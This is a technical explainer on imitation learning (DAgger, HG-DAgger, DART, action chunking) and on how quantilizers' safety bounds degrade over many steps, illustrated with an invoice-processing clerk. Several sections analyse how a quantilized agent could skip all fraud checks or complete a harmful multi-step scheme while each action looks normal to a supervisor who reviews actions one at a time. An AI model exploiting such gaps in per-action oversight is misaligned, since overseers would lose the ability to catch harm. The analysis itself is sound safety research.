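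The main reason for using a model as the teacher is that a person would take too long. If a student produces 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each, the teacher has to judge five million tokens. At ten seconds per token, a person would need nearly 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. A teacher model also supplies its full set of probabilities, which a person can't do, so the student learns how much variation is normal as well as which token is most likely.

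For agents that use software, developers can ask for corrections to whole actions, which are far fewer than tokens. A reviewer finds the first wrong action in a failed run and writes down what the agent should have done instead. The developers then add the corrected step to the training data. The reviewer can be a person or, at much lower cost, a stronger model.

A stronger model may be a good teacher if an employer only wants the invoices processed correctly, but it is a doubtful one if the employer wants to know what the clerk would have done. When the assistant opens the wrong supplier's record, the teacher's recommendation depends on its own training and may be a quick fix that the clerk would never consider. The teacher also has no more information than the assistant about a phone call that nobody recorded. If a quantilizer used an assistant trained this way as its base distribution,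 some of the harmful actions in that distribution would come from the teacher rather than from any person.

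## What prevents drift, and what does it ask of the people imitated?

A competent clerk stays out of the states where the assistant needs help, so more recordings of her work don't prevent drift. The alternative is to let the assistant reach those states and then ask her what she would have done. The standard way of doing this is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011.

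### One round with the clerk

DAgger starts from an ordinary cloned policy and repeats three steps. The engineer runs the current policy on the task. The expert goes through the states the policy reached and gives the action she would take in each. The engineer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the combined set. After the last round, the engineer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

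Suppose the employer has cloned an assistant from 1,000 recorded invoices, which contain 100,000 pairs of a state and an action. The assistant then processes 20 new invoices in a test copy of the software. On three of them it picks the wrong supplier at step 12 and spends the remaining 88 steps on screens the clerk rarely sees. The clerk goes through all 2,000 screens and marks what she would have done on each. On the 264 screens that follow a wrong supplier, she nearly always marks that she would go back to the supplier search.

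The next assistant learns to go back, which may bring it to another unfamiliar screen, such as a search page with the wrong name still in the box. The next round of questions covers that screen. The old recordings stay in the training set so that the assistant can still do the ordinary work. The clerk needs more than five and a half hours to answer the round's questions at ten seconds each.

### From T² to μT

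The benefit of these answers depends on μ, the most that one wrong action can cost if the clerk then takes over. (Ross and colleagues call it u.) To see why, imagine a series of mixed runs in which the assistant does the first t steps and the clerk does the rest. At t = 0 the clerk does everything, and at t = 100 the assistant does. Each run in the series gives the assistant one more step than the run before. The two runs are alike up to that step and the clerk finishes both, so the added cost is at most μ if the assistant's action differs from hers, and zero if it doesn't. Write ε_t for the chance that they differ at step t. Adding up the whole series gives

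J(π) − J(π*) ≤ μ(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = μTε.

The assistant's own actions determine which state it is in at step t, so ε here is its error rate in the states it reaches itself. DAgger collects the data needed to reduce that error rate.

Every new policy leads to new states. Ross and colleagues treat this difficulty as a problem in *online learning*, where a learner picks a policy, finds out its loss, and picks again. The loss in each round is the policy's error in the states it reached. The learner's *regret* is its average error over all rounds minus that of the single policy that would have done best on the states from all rounds combined. A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

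For example, the assistants in five rounds might have errors of 10, 4, 2, 1 and 1 per cent, an average of 3.6. If the best single policy in hindsight errs in 0.5 per cent of all the states collected, the regret is 3.1 percentage points. Suppose that after 50 rounds the regret is down to 0.5 points and the hindsight policy still errs in 0.5 per cent of states. The 50 assistants then average 1 per cent, so at least one of them errs in at most 1 per cent of the states it reaches itself. The μTε bound uses this kind of error rate.

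Retraining on everything collected so far is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with one lowest point. In that case, one more batch of answers moves the best policy only a little. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so for most modern imitators this argument gives reason for optimism but doesn't prove that retraining is no-regret.

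The full guarantee is that the extra cost is at most μTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error of the best policy in hindsight. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes about μT rounds if each round includes unlimited runs, and about μ²T² rounds if each includes only a few. For a task with μ = 2 and T = 100, the second figure is 40,000 rounds, though far fewer have been enough in practice.

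### When the clerk can't repair the slip

If a slip ruins everything after it, even the clerk can't help by taking over, and μ can be as large as T. The bound is then T²ε, the same form as for plain cloning. Ross and colleagues point this out, and they expect μ to stay small where the expert can get back to her usual states within a few steps.

Using a single μ for every step overstates the expected loss when only a few steps are dangerous. Suppose a wrong action adds 1 to the total loss on 95 of the 100 steps, but adds 100 on the other five, such as releasing a payment. With an error rate of 0.001 at every step, the bound μTε gives 10, while summing the steps separately gives 0.095 + 0.5, or about 0.6. If the clerk's extra answers cut the error rate tenfold on only the five dangerous steps, the total falls to about 0.15. So an employer who has a limited amount of the clerk's time should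 use it on the screens where mistakes are permanent.

### Falls per lap

Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two methods in 2010 that gradually hand control from the expert to the learner. Forward training uses a separate policy for every step. The engineer trains a policy for step 1, runs it to see which states come up at step 2, trains a policy on those states, and so on. Each policy learns from the states it will meet when it runs. But a 100-step invoice requires 100 policies, and the engineer can't stop training until all of them are done.

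The other method, SMILe, starts with the expert making every decision. Each round trains a new policy on the states that the current mixture of expert and learned policies reaches, then gives the new policy part of the expert's share of decisions. At the end, the engineer removes the expert, and the remaining mixture picks one of the trained policies at random for each decision. If each round transfers a tenth of the expert's remaining share, the first policy, which is a plain clone, has the largest share of the final mixture after 20 rounds, about 11 per cent.

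Ross and colleagues compared these approaches in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and the learner was a simple linear controller that updated its steering five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps because the expert's laps were all very similar. With SMILe, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

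In Super Mario Bros., where Mario has to cross a stage about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the expert was a planning program with full access to the state of the game. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its runs never showed how to get past an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger learned to get unstuck and averaged 2,980 units when the learner controlled every run after the first round. It averaged 3,030 when the planner also chose some of the actions, with its share halving every round. The small gain probably came from the planner freeing Mario during data collection, which gave more varied examples than hundreds of frames of him standing at the same wall.

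Both results are strong evidence that corrections work when the problem is missing recovery data. But only the kart expert was a person, and both learners were linear models that could not have copied their experts closely with any amount of data.

### Answering without steering

DAgger requires a person to give the right action without seeing it carried out. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain why this is hard for a driver. People normally turn the wheel a little, see what the car does, and adjust. If the learner is driving, the expert's wheel does nothing. If control switches back and forth at random, as in the version of DAgger that mixes in the expert's actions, the car seems to respond late. Drivers may then overcorrect, so the recorded actions differ from what they would do in an ordinary car.

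In one experiment, correcting a robot's own attempts produced worse policies than giving it more demonstrations. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) describes how ten Berkeley students each taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then each gave 40 more in the same way and also corrected 40 of the robot's attempts, by watching them at half speed and marking with a mouse what the robot should have done. Policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for those trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 corrected attempts.

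The researchers then asked five of the students to demonstrate the task and afterwards mark the same movements with the mouse. The correlation between the demonstrated and marked movements was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it. It would have been close to 1 if the students had reproduced their own actions. What people indicate they would do can therefore be quite a poor record of what they do.

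The policies trained on corrections also had to learn harder manoeuvres, because recovering from the robot's failed attempts required backing up or changing direction quickly. Laskey and colleagues found that these policies had a larger error on held-out data (3.4 against 2.1 millimetres for extension), but either the harder manoeuvres or inconsistent corrections could have caused this.

Their simulations help separate the two. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds with a perfect programmed supervisor, corrections beat demonstrations when the learner was a linear model. With decision trees that could represent the supervisor, both methods matched it after about the same amount of data, and they performed alike even when 30 per cent of the labels were random. DAgger's advantage in the kart and Mario games may therefore come partly from the linear learners, and large networks may gain less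 from it. This agrees with the lower bounds of Foster and colleagues, who found that for some sets of policies, questions can't improve the worst-case growth rate.

Laskey and colleagues also show that a policy can have low regret and still perform badly. In their example, a racing car has to choose between a paved road and a worse dirt road. An early policy takes the dirt road. The supervisor marks that turn as wrong but also says how to drive on dirt, and most of the new data now comes from there. The learner ends up on the dirt road, agreeing with the supervisor nearly everywhere along it. Its regret is low because regret compares it with the best policy for the states it collected. Laskey and colleagues prove that on some tasks this can happen even with unlimited data, while demonstrations alone lead to the best available policy. The model in their proof is too simple to get both roads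 right, and a more flexible one could avoid the problem.

A clerk has some advantages over a driver. Her screen stays the same until she acts, so delay matters less, and she can often predict what a click will do. But after several hours of marking screens, she is likely to give the answer that takes the least thought, and the assistant can't distinguish those answers from careful ones.

### Letting the person take over

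In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger, a person watches the learner and decides when to step in. When she sees that it has entered an unsafe state, she takes full control, brings it back to safety, and then returns control to it. Because she has full control, she gets normal feedback on her actions. The system records only what she does during these recoveries, so the data consist mostly of examples that the original recordings lacked.

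Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. They started with a policy cloned from 10,000 human actions, then trained it for five more rounds with each of three methods: plain cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger. Each round added about 2,000 actions. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the expert's share of control fell from 85 per cent towards 44 per cent. The researchers suspect that the apparent lag made the driver's labels worse, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

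They also trained several networks at once and measured doubt by how much the networks disagreed. They recorded the level of doubt whenever the driver took over, and used these records to estimate the level at which a person would start to worry. As future work, they suggest using this threshold to decide when a trained policy should hand control to a safer, more conservative controller.

The method depends on the person noticing trouble in time. In the invoice task, the clerk may notice the wrong supplier only at step 22, when no purchase order matches. Her recovery teaches the assistant how to get from step 22 back to the right supplier. The new data doesn't correct the choice at step 12, so the assistant may keep making the same mistake and repairing it. Engineers could also ask her about the steps before each takeover, but she would again be labeling steps without controlling the task.

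### Disturbing the demonstrator

A person can also demonstrate recovery without the learner taking control. In *noise injection*, the system disturbs her actions while she works, and she corrects for the disturbance. The system records the actions she intended, so the learner copies her corrections but not the noise. A person makes these corrections, unlike the ones NVIDIA's engineers calculated for shifted camera images.

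An employer might have the test software replace one in 100 of the clerk's clicks with a click on the neighbouring menu item. That gives about one disturbance per invoice, so 1,000 invoices would contain about 1,000 examples of the clerk recovering.

The disturbances are most useful if they resemble the learner's own mistakes, so *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adjusts the noise to match them. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) explains the reasoning. The difference between the states visited by the disturbed expert and by the learner is at most T × √(KL/2), where KL measures how far apart their distributions over whole runs are and is zero when they are the same. Estimating KL directly would mean running the learner. DART instead compares the learner's actions with the expert's on the expert's disturbed runs, and chooses the noise that best accounts for the differences. If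 the learner's movements are typically off by two millimetres, the noise will be about that size too. The engineer then collects more demonstrations, retrains the learner and adjusts the noise again.

On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, DART's disturbances lowered the supervisor's total reward by 5 per cent during training, while the policies DAgger ran to collect data earned 80 per cent less than the supervisor. Human supervisors also used DART to teach a Toyota robot to grasp objects in a cluttered space, and the robot performed on average 62 per cent better than with plain cloning. A firm that can't risk letting a half-trained assistant work on its accounts has good reason to prefer DART.

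Recent theory suggests the tuning may be unnecessary. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) prove that noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, is enough to prevent exponential growth of error in continuous control. This is consistent with the worst case in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, which rules out any fix that leaves the recordings unchanged, because adding noise changes them. The noise works because it pushes the machine in the directions in which an error could grow, so the expert demonstrates the right response there. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise did about as well as the repeated rounds of DAgger and DART, and on Humanoid those methods sometimes did worse than noise.

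The proof assumes an expert who always responds to a state in the same way and who brings the machine back after any moderate push. A clerk choosing from a menu is a different case. An assistant that confuses suppliers with similar names is unlikely to pick a neighbouring option at random, so the clerk's employer would do better to insert mistakes that the assistant has actually made. Noise also produces few serious errors. If the clerk corrects every small slip at once, the recordings won't show what she would do after the same invoice had gone out four times.

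### Committing to several actions

*Action chunking* is another common defence in robotics, and it needs nothing more from the demonstrator. The policy observes the situation once, predicts several actions, and carries out some or all of them before observing again. This seems a strange way to reduce drift, since the policy reacts to its errors less often.

The earlier slider, which returns halfway to the centre by itself, shows how planning several pushes at once can help. The operator's pushes leave only a tenth of any deviation, but on a slider with reversed wiring the same pushes make the deviation grow at every step. An imitator that plans four pushes at once on the reversed slider copies the operator's whole sequence, in which the second push is a tenth of the first and the third a hundredth. After one bad push, its remaining pushes are very small, and the slider settles by itself.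 The table starts from a deviation of 1.

| What the imitator responds to | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current position, at every step | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| The starting position, with four pushes planned at once | 1.10 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| The position one step earlier, at every step | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks of actions keep error from growing exponentially when the machine is stable without any control. If it isn't stable, the deviation grows while each chunk runs without correction, so the demonstrations have to change. In a simulated tool-hanging task, committing to slightly more actions at a time drastically raised the success rate.

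Two papers from August 2026 question whether this is the main reason chunking works in practice. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, attribute most of the benefit to the demonstrators' memory. People act on things they saw earlier, but most robot policies receive only the last one or two images. Executing a chunk lets a policy continue what it started. When the researchers replaced the demonstrators with programs that responded only to the current state, policies did best with a new observation after every action. On a furniture assembly task, reducing compounding error directly with HG-DAgger changed the best chunk length much less than changing the type of demonstrator did. Policies with a long enough memory no longer benefited from chunks.

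Zeng and colleagues' results conflict with the tool-hanging experiment, in which chunks helped even though the expert had no memory. They suggest that the experiment's small training set increased compounding error, or that keeping only the successful runs made the expert, which failed about 30 per cent of the time, appear to have a memory. They trained on at least 200 demonstrations per task, so compounding error may still be a good reason to use chunks when data is scarce.

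Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from some steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the observation from ten steps back predicted a person's action better than the current one. Delayed policies succeeded at least as often as policies that executed chunks. Lazzati and colleagues conclude from theory and experiments that acting on old observations is often enough to reduce compounding error as much as chunking does. The last row of the table shows why this works, because the operator there has removed nine-tenths of a deviation by the next step, so an imitator that works from the earlier position learns to push very gently.

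On other tasks, delay alone explained only part of the benefit of chunking. A chunked policy learns to predict an action at many different delays, and Lazzati and colleagues argue that it therefore behaves like a group of policies whose errors partly cancel. They matched chunking's performance by choosing the delay at random.

In both papers, chunking looks more like a way of coping with human demonstrators than a cure for drift. For office work, Zeng and colleagues' remedy, a longer memory, seems better, provided the model doesn't just learn to repeat its last action. With chunking, an assistant that fills in five fields without checking the screen in between may type the last four entries into a warning box that opened after the first.

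### One answer per screen

These methods are meant to produce an assistant that does what the clerk would probably do. That is not enough for a quantilizer, which selects from the high-scoring end of the clerk's distribution of actions, where some actions may be rare.

In the mismatched invoice example, the clerk approves 2 per cent of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises this to 20 per cent. DAgger records one answer for each state the assistant visits. On such an invoice, that answer will most likely be "return it" or "ask a colleague", so an engineer can't tell from it whether the clerk approves 2 per cent of the time or never. Estimating the 2 per cent to within about half a percentage point takes nearly 800 answers on equivalent screens. To be 95 per cent confident that she does something ruinous no more than once in a million decisions, the engineer would need about three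 million answers, none of them ruinous. At ten seconds each, these would take her roughly four years of full-time work.

The clerk's answers may not be fair samples of her behaviour either. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* notes, in a 2022 discussion of DAgger, that people may respond differently to the same state because they also act on memory. If the clerk gives two different answers, an engineer can't tell whether she varies at random or remembers something the screen doesn't show. When someone asks her what she would do, she will probably describe her best practice. She may say "ask a colleague" every time and still approve the odd invoice at five o'clock.

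That bias makes the assistant safer to imitate, but it also removes some of the variation that a quantilizer works with. DAgger, as Ross and colleagues define it, removes all of it by returning a policy that always makes the same choice in a given state, so quantilizing that policy would change nothing. An engineer can use the same data to train a model that outputs probabilities, but its probabilities for rare actions will come mostly from how it generalises between screens, and the DAgger guarantee doesn't cover them. An error rate of 0.1 per cent in the states the assistant itself reaches is excellent for processing invoices, but it allows a small chance, on every screen, of an action the clerk would never take. A quantilizer could multiply that chance, and it would also reach states that the assistant never visited while the clerk was answering questions.

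## Does a per-action quantilizer bound survive many steps if the imitator is perfect?

Suppose the imitator gives each action exactly the probability that the clerk would in every state, including screens she has never reached. Run on its own, it doesn't drift, and its expected cost equals hers. But a quantilizer applied to it at every step selects 100 times for each invoice.

At a single decision, selection raises the expected cost by at most a factor of 1/q. Over T decisions, the tightest bound that holds for every task and every cost is a factor of (1/q)^T. With q = 0.1 and T = 100, that factor is 10^100.

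### How the ratios multiply

The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor. Some describe the environment, such as the chance that a certain screen loads or that a supplier replies. The others describe the agent's choices. Write P for the environment's probabilities and D for the clerk's. Then

D(trajectory) = P(s₁) × D(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × D(a₂|s₂) × … × D(a_T|s_T).

The state includes any relevant history, so the formula also covers a clerk who acts on what she remembers. For the quantilizer, each D(a|s) becomes Q(a|s). The P factors stay the same, because the software responds to a click in the same way whoever makes it. They cancel when one probability is divided by the other:

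Q(trajectory)/D(trajectory) = Q(a₁|s₁)/D(a₁|s₁) × … × Q(a_T|s_T)/D(a_T|s_T) ≤ (1/q)^T.

Each of the T ratios is at most 1/q, which gives the inequality. The rest of the argument is the same as for a single decision, with trajectories in place of actions:

expected cost with per-action selection ≤ (1/q)^T × the clerk's expected cost.

This limit becomes useless once it allows a probability of 1. Suppose the clerk has a one-in-a-million chance, per task, of doing something ruinous.

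| q | Factor after 100 steps | Steps until the limit allows certain ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^100 | 6 |
| 0.5 | about 10^30 | 20 |
| 0.9 | about 37,600 | 132 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 1,375 |

Only the setting in the last row gives much protection over a whole invoice, but a quantilizer with q = 0.99 discards only the lowest-scoring 1% of the clerk's actions at each step.

The one-decision bound holds at every step. At step 50, the assistant's expected cost from that one choice is still at most 1/q times the clerk's on the same screen. But the assistant's earlier choices led it to that screen, which the clerk might almost never have reached. Selection therefore causes state drift even when the copy is perfect.

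### Nine skipped checks

An agent can reach this limit exactly. Suppose the firm has nine checks that protect it from a fraudulent invoice, such as comparing the bank details with the supplier's record. The clerk skips each check one time in ten, independently of the others. Skipping is always the fastest option, so a score based on speed ranks it first. Any single check would catch the fraud, so the firm loses money only if she skips all nine.

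The clerk skips all nine checks with probability 0.1^9, or one in a billion. A per-action quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the top tenth of her distribution at each check, and that tenth consists entirely of skipping. It therefore skips all nine with certainty and pays every fraudulent invoice. Its probability of skipping all nine is (1/q)^9, or a billion, times hers. A quantilizer applied once to the whole task can raise the probability of any complete course of action by at most a factor of ten, so it would skip all nine checks with probability at most one in a hundred million.

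The clerk skips each of these checks every day, so a supervisor reviewing the per-action quantilizer's actions one at a time would find nothing unusual. The supervisor would see the problem immediately from a weekly count of skipped checks.

The example depends on her lapses being independent. Suppose instead that she hurries through one invoice in ten, skipping every check on it, and skips none on the others. She still skips each check 10 per cent of the time, but she now pays a tenth of fraudulent invoices herself. The quantilizer always skips the first check. After that, the history shows a clerk in a hurry, who would skip the rest anyway, so the quantilizer can't make skipping them any more likely. It therefore multiplies her rate of paying fraudulent invoices by 10 instead of a billion. The factor reaches the full (1/q)^T only if her choice at every step still varies given the history,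 so it is largest for the clerk who pays the fewest fraudulent invoices herself.

### When the factor stays at 1/q

The factor doesn't grow with T in one simple case. Suppose the total cost is a sum of separate costs, one for each step, and each depends only on the action at that step. Suppose also that no action affects any later state. The expected total is then just the sum of the expected costs, and the one-decision bound applies to each term:

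Σ E_Q[c_t(a_t)] ≤ Σ (1/q) × E_D[c_t(a_t)] = (1/q) × the clerk's expected total.

A long task then behaves like a series of unrelated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* relies on this kind of independence assumption about costs.

The nine checks fail the second condition. The whole loss occurs at the last step, when the payment goes out, but the earlier skips determine whether that payment is fraudulent. In intermediate cases, where an action's effects last for m steps and then vanish, the same argument gives a factor of (1/q)^m. For q = 0.1 and m = 3, that factor is 1,000, however long the task is.

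The first condition can fail even when the decisions look unrelated. Suppose the firm receives ten large invoices a week, and the clerk pays each one a month early with probability 0.1, because that clears it from her list. One early payment does no harm, but five or more in a week leave too little in the account for the payroll. The clerk causes this in about 0.16 per cent of weeks, or once in 12 years. A quantilizer that handles each invoice separately with q = 0.1 pays all ten early and misses the payroll every week. That is about 600 times the clerk's rate, whereas the bound for separate costs would have allowed at most 10 times.

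A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained Simply Quantilizers* gives the same warning about a quantilizer that trades shares and makes a new selection each day. Correlations between days can compound into a worse result than the single-day bound suggests. An employer who wants to rely on the mild case therefore has to know something about the costs, which the one-decision bound didn't require.

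### What whole-task selection gives up

MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper mentions a problem with repeated games, which already appears with two games. Suppose the clerk handles two unrelated invoices, and "very fast" means within the fastest tenth of her usual handling. She is very fast on both in one pair out of 100. A quantilizer that selects separately for each invoice, with q = 0.1, is very fast on both every time. If handling both very fast causes harm, that harm is 100 times as common as with the clerk alone. A quantilizer that ranks pairs and selects from the top tenth is very fast on both in one pair out of ten, which stays within the tenfold limit.

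Choosing from the top tenth of complete sequences raises the score less than choosing from the top tenth in each game. Suppose the clerk's scores in the games are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Choosing from the top tenth in a single game gains 1.75 standard deviations on average. Over 100 games, good and bad results mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total score is only ten times that of one game. The top tenth of complete sequences therefore beats the average total by a mean of 17.5 single-game standard deviations, or about 0.18 per game.

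| Number of games | Gain per game, selecting in each game | Gain per game, selecting whole sequences | Limit on cost, selecting in each game | Limit on cost, selecting whole sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 0.55 | 10^10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 0.18 | 10^100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 | 10^1,000 | 10 |

Whole-sequence selection gains only 0.18 standard deviations per game, which makes the assistant barely better than the clerk, and the advantage shrinks as the job gets longer. The low score comes from the limit itself, because no other method with the same tenfold cap on every sequence can have a higher expected score. To keep the total factor at 10 over 100 games, a per-game quantilizer would need q = 0.977. It would discard only the worst 2.3 per cent of the clerk's choices and gain about 0.055 standard deviations per game, less than a third of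 what whole-sequence selection gains.

To match the per-game quantilizer's score over 100 games, the employer would have to select among whole sequences with a q of about 10^−68. The limit on cost would then be 10^68, which is much smaller than 10^100 but still useless in practice.

Whole-sequence selection gains more when scores are positively correlated than when games are independent. A real clerk's results are correlated because she has good and bad weeks and some of her methods are consistently faster. If the scores of any two games have a correlation of 0.1, the gain from whole-sequence selection over 100 games rises from 0.18 to 0.58 per game. If the base distribution covers several clerks and one of them has a much better procedure, selecting whole sequences can pick out that procedure without making every small choice unusual.

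Sampling also gets harder when each draw covers many steps. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* suggests drawing many samples to estimate the score that marks the top fraction, then drawing again until one exceeds it. With q = 0.1, the second stage takes ten draws on average. That is easy when each draw is one click, but if each draw is a month of bookkeeping, the employer needs a realistic test copy of the firm's accounts and of everyone who deals with them.

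### Selecting luck along with skill

Ranking complete runs requires some way to handle chance events, which the assistant can't choose, such as whether a supplier picks up the phone. For multi-step tasks, Carey therefore defines the options as whole policies, each scored by its total over an episode. A fixed list of clicks is enough if the software always responds in the same way. Otherwise, each option has to include what to do after each possible response.

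Selecting finished runs instead can break the tenfold limit. Suppose the clerk handles one type of invoice by phoning the supplier 20 per cent of the time and otherwise sending an email, which takes days. Suppliers answer 40 per cent of calls. If nobody answers, she approves the invoice anyway one time in six and otherwise waits. The score is 1 if the invoice is finished the same day and 0 if not.

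In 8 per cent of runs, she phones and someone answers. In another 2 per cent, nobody answers and she approves without confirmation. These two kinds of run make up exactly the top tenth. A fifth of the selected runs contain an unconfirmed approval, ten times her usual rate, so they stay within the limit. But in these runs she always phones, and she always approves when nobody answers. A policy cloned from them does the same, and since suppliers still miss 60 per cent of calls, it approves without confirmation on 60 per cent of invoices.

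| Agent | Unconfirmed approvals | Compared with the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 2% | 1 |
| Top tenth of her recorded runs | 20% | 10 |
| Assistant cloned from those runs | 60% | 30 |
| Quantilizer over complete policies, q = 0.1 | 20% | 10 |

The cloned assistant breaks the limit because the recordings were selected partly for suppliers who answered. It copies the clerk's choices from those runs but not the luck. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, describe the same problem more generally. Conditioning whole trajectories on success also conditions the chance events, which makes the environment look more favourable than it is. They show that this is equivalent to conditioning each action separately if the environment is deterministic, but the two can differ when chance plays a part.

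The method in the last row of the table keeps to the limit by sampling policies. Before the task begins, the engineer draws what the clerk would do in each situation that could arise, for example by fixing the random numbers that her model uses. "Phone, and approve if nobody answers" comes up in one draw out of 30, and "phone, and wait if nobody answers" in one out of six. The first policy always finishes the same day and the second does so 40 per cent of the time, so the top tenth of draws consists of all those with the first policy and some with the second. The quantilizer therefore uses the first policy a third of the time. Since 60 per cent of those calls go unanswered, it approves without an answer 20 per cent of the time.

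To rank policies this way, the engineer needs each policy's average score over all the chance events that could affect it. One recorded run per policy isn't enough, even if the set of recordings is large.

### Who takes the next action?

A per-action quantilizer has a different problem with scoring. The value of an action in the middle of a task depends on what follows, so scoring it requires an assumption about the later actions. It is convenient to assume that the clerk takes them with her ordinary probabilities, because the recordings show how her runs usually end after each action. But the quantilizer will take those actions itself, applying the same kind of selection to each one.

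Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, call this mismatch *predictor-policy incoherence*. They studied agents that predict what a successful player would do next and then do it. In their example, a player picks diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Picking three diamonds always wins. Picking a heart first wins half the time, whatever the player picks next. Every other sequence loses.

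Suppose the model learned from players who choose at random. These players win a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond and half the time after starting with a heart, so a third of winners started with a diamond and two thirds with a heart. An agent that imitates winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three, even though it would always complete the three diamonds if it started with one. The model's predictions are already perfect, so more data of the same kind or a larger network wouldn't help.

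Quantilizing each card separately, with q = 0.5 and later cards assumed to be random, always produces the mistake. A heart scores higher as the first card, so the quantilizer never plays a diamond first. The table compares this with two other selection methods, with ties split evenly. The last column shows how many times more likely each method makes its most favoured sequence than random play does.

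| Method, with q = 0.5 | Chance of winning | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 37.5% | 1 |
| Select each card, assuming later cards are random | 50% | 2 |
| Select each card, assuming later cards are also selected | 100% | 8 |
| Select whole sequences | 62.5% | 2 |

The third method wins every time, and its likelihood ratio is the full (1/q)^3. Selecting whole sequences keeps the ratio at 2 and avoids the scoring problem, because each sequence already includes its later cards.

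Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions reduces incoherence and, in the limit, leads to an optimal policy. In the card game, each further round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the chance rises from a third to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths. They also trained small models on simple games and found that retraining made the agents more coherent.

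For a quantilizer, however, this remedy replaces the base distribution. After several rounds, the model represents what earlier versions of the agent did, and a tenfold limit relative to that model may allow a much larger factor relative to the clerk. An engineer can instead keep the clerk's distribution and correct only the scores, working backwards from the last action, whose score needs no assumption about later ones. Once the engineer knows the quantilizer's choice at that step, they can score the step before it correctly, and so on back to the start. Karwowski and Douglas use a similar procedure for a softer kind of selection and show that it produces a coherent policy after at most T passes.

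Correcting the scores doesn't change the limit of (1/q)^T, which holds for any way of ranking actions, but it can bring an agent much closer to that limit. The nine skipped checks each saved time immediately, so even an incoherent quantilizer ranked every skip first. Suppose instead that a harmful scheme takes nine actions, each with a human probability of 0.1, and that the first eight slow the work down while the ninth brings a large gain in the score. An incoherent quantilizer scores the first action as if the clerk would take the other eight, which gives a one in a hundred million chance of finishing. The action therefore gets a low score, and the quantilizer never begins the scheme. A coherent quantilizer scores the first action as the start of a scheme it will finish, so if the gain is large enough, it ranks that action first and carries out the whole scheme.

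Incoherence therefore gives some accidental protection against harm that needs a long run of unusual actions, but ordinary training may remove that protection. Douglas and colleagues note that developers commonly turn language models into assistants by training them further on their own outputs, and suggest that this makes the models more capable partly by reducing incoherence.

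## What does imitation error do to the bound over many steps?

In practice, a quantilizer selects from an imperfect copy of the clerk, so three policies matter: the clerk's, the imitator's and the quantilizer's. The cap of 1/q limits how far the quantilizer departs from the imitator, and the per-step error ε limits how far the imitator departs from the clerk. A guarantee about the clerk has to combine these limits, but they don't combine well because the first is on a ratio of probabilities and the second is on a difference between them.

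### One selection for the whole task

Each complete task has a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the task ruins the firm and 0 otherwise. The clerk's expected loss is h and the imitator's is m. Since the clerk's choices vary, ε is the average total variation distance between her policy and the imitator's in the states she visits.

As in Ross and Bagnell's proof, which *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) sets out, the imitator leaves her path in at most a fraction Tε of runs. Leaving it now costs at most 1 for the whole run instead of 1 for every remaining step, so the second factor of T disappears:

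m ≤ h + Tε.

Whole-task quantilization multiplies the imitator's expected cost by at most 1/q, which gives

expected cost ≤ (1/q)(h + Tε).

With q = 0.01, T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the error term Tε/q is 1. The quantity being bounded can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative even if the clerk never does any harm. Lowering the error term to 0.01 requires an ε of one in a million. If the task is ten times as long, or q is ten times smaller, ε must also be ten times smaller.

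The bound depends on a limit to hidden losses. Carey proves that without one, no guarantee holds for a strategy that gives any probability to an action missing from the base distribution.

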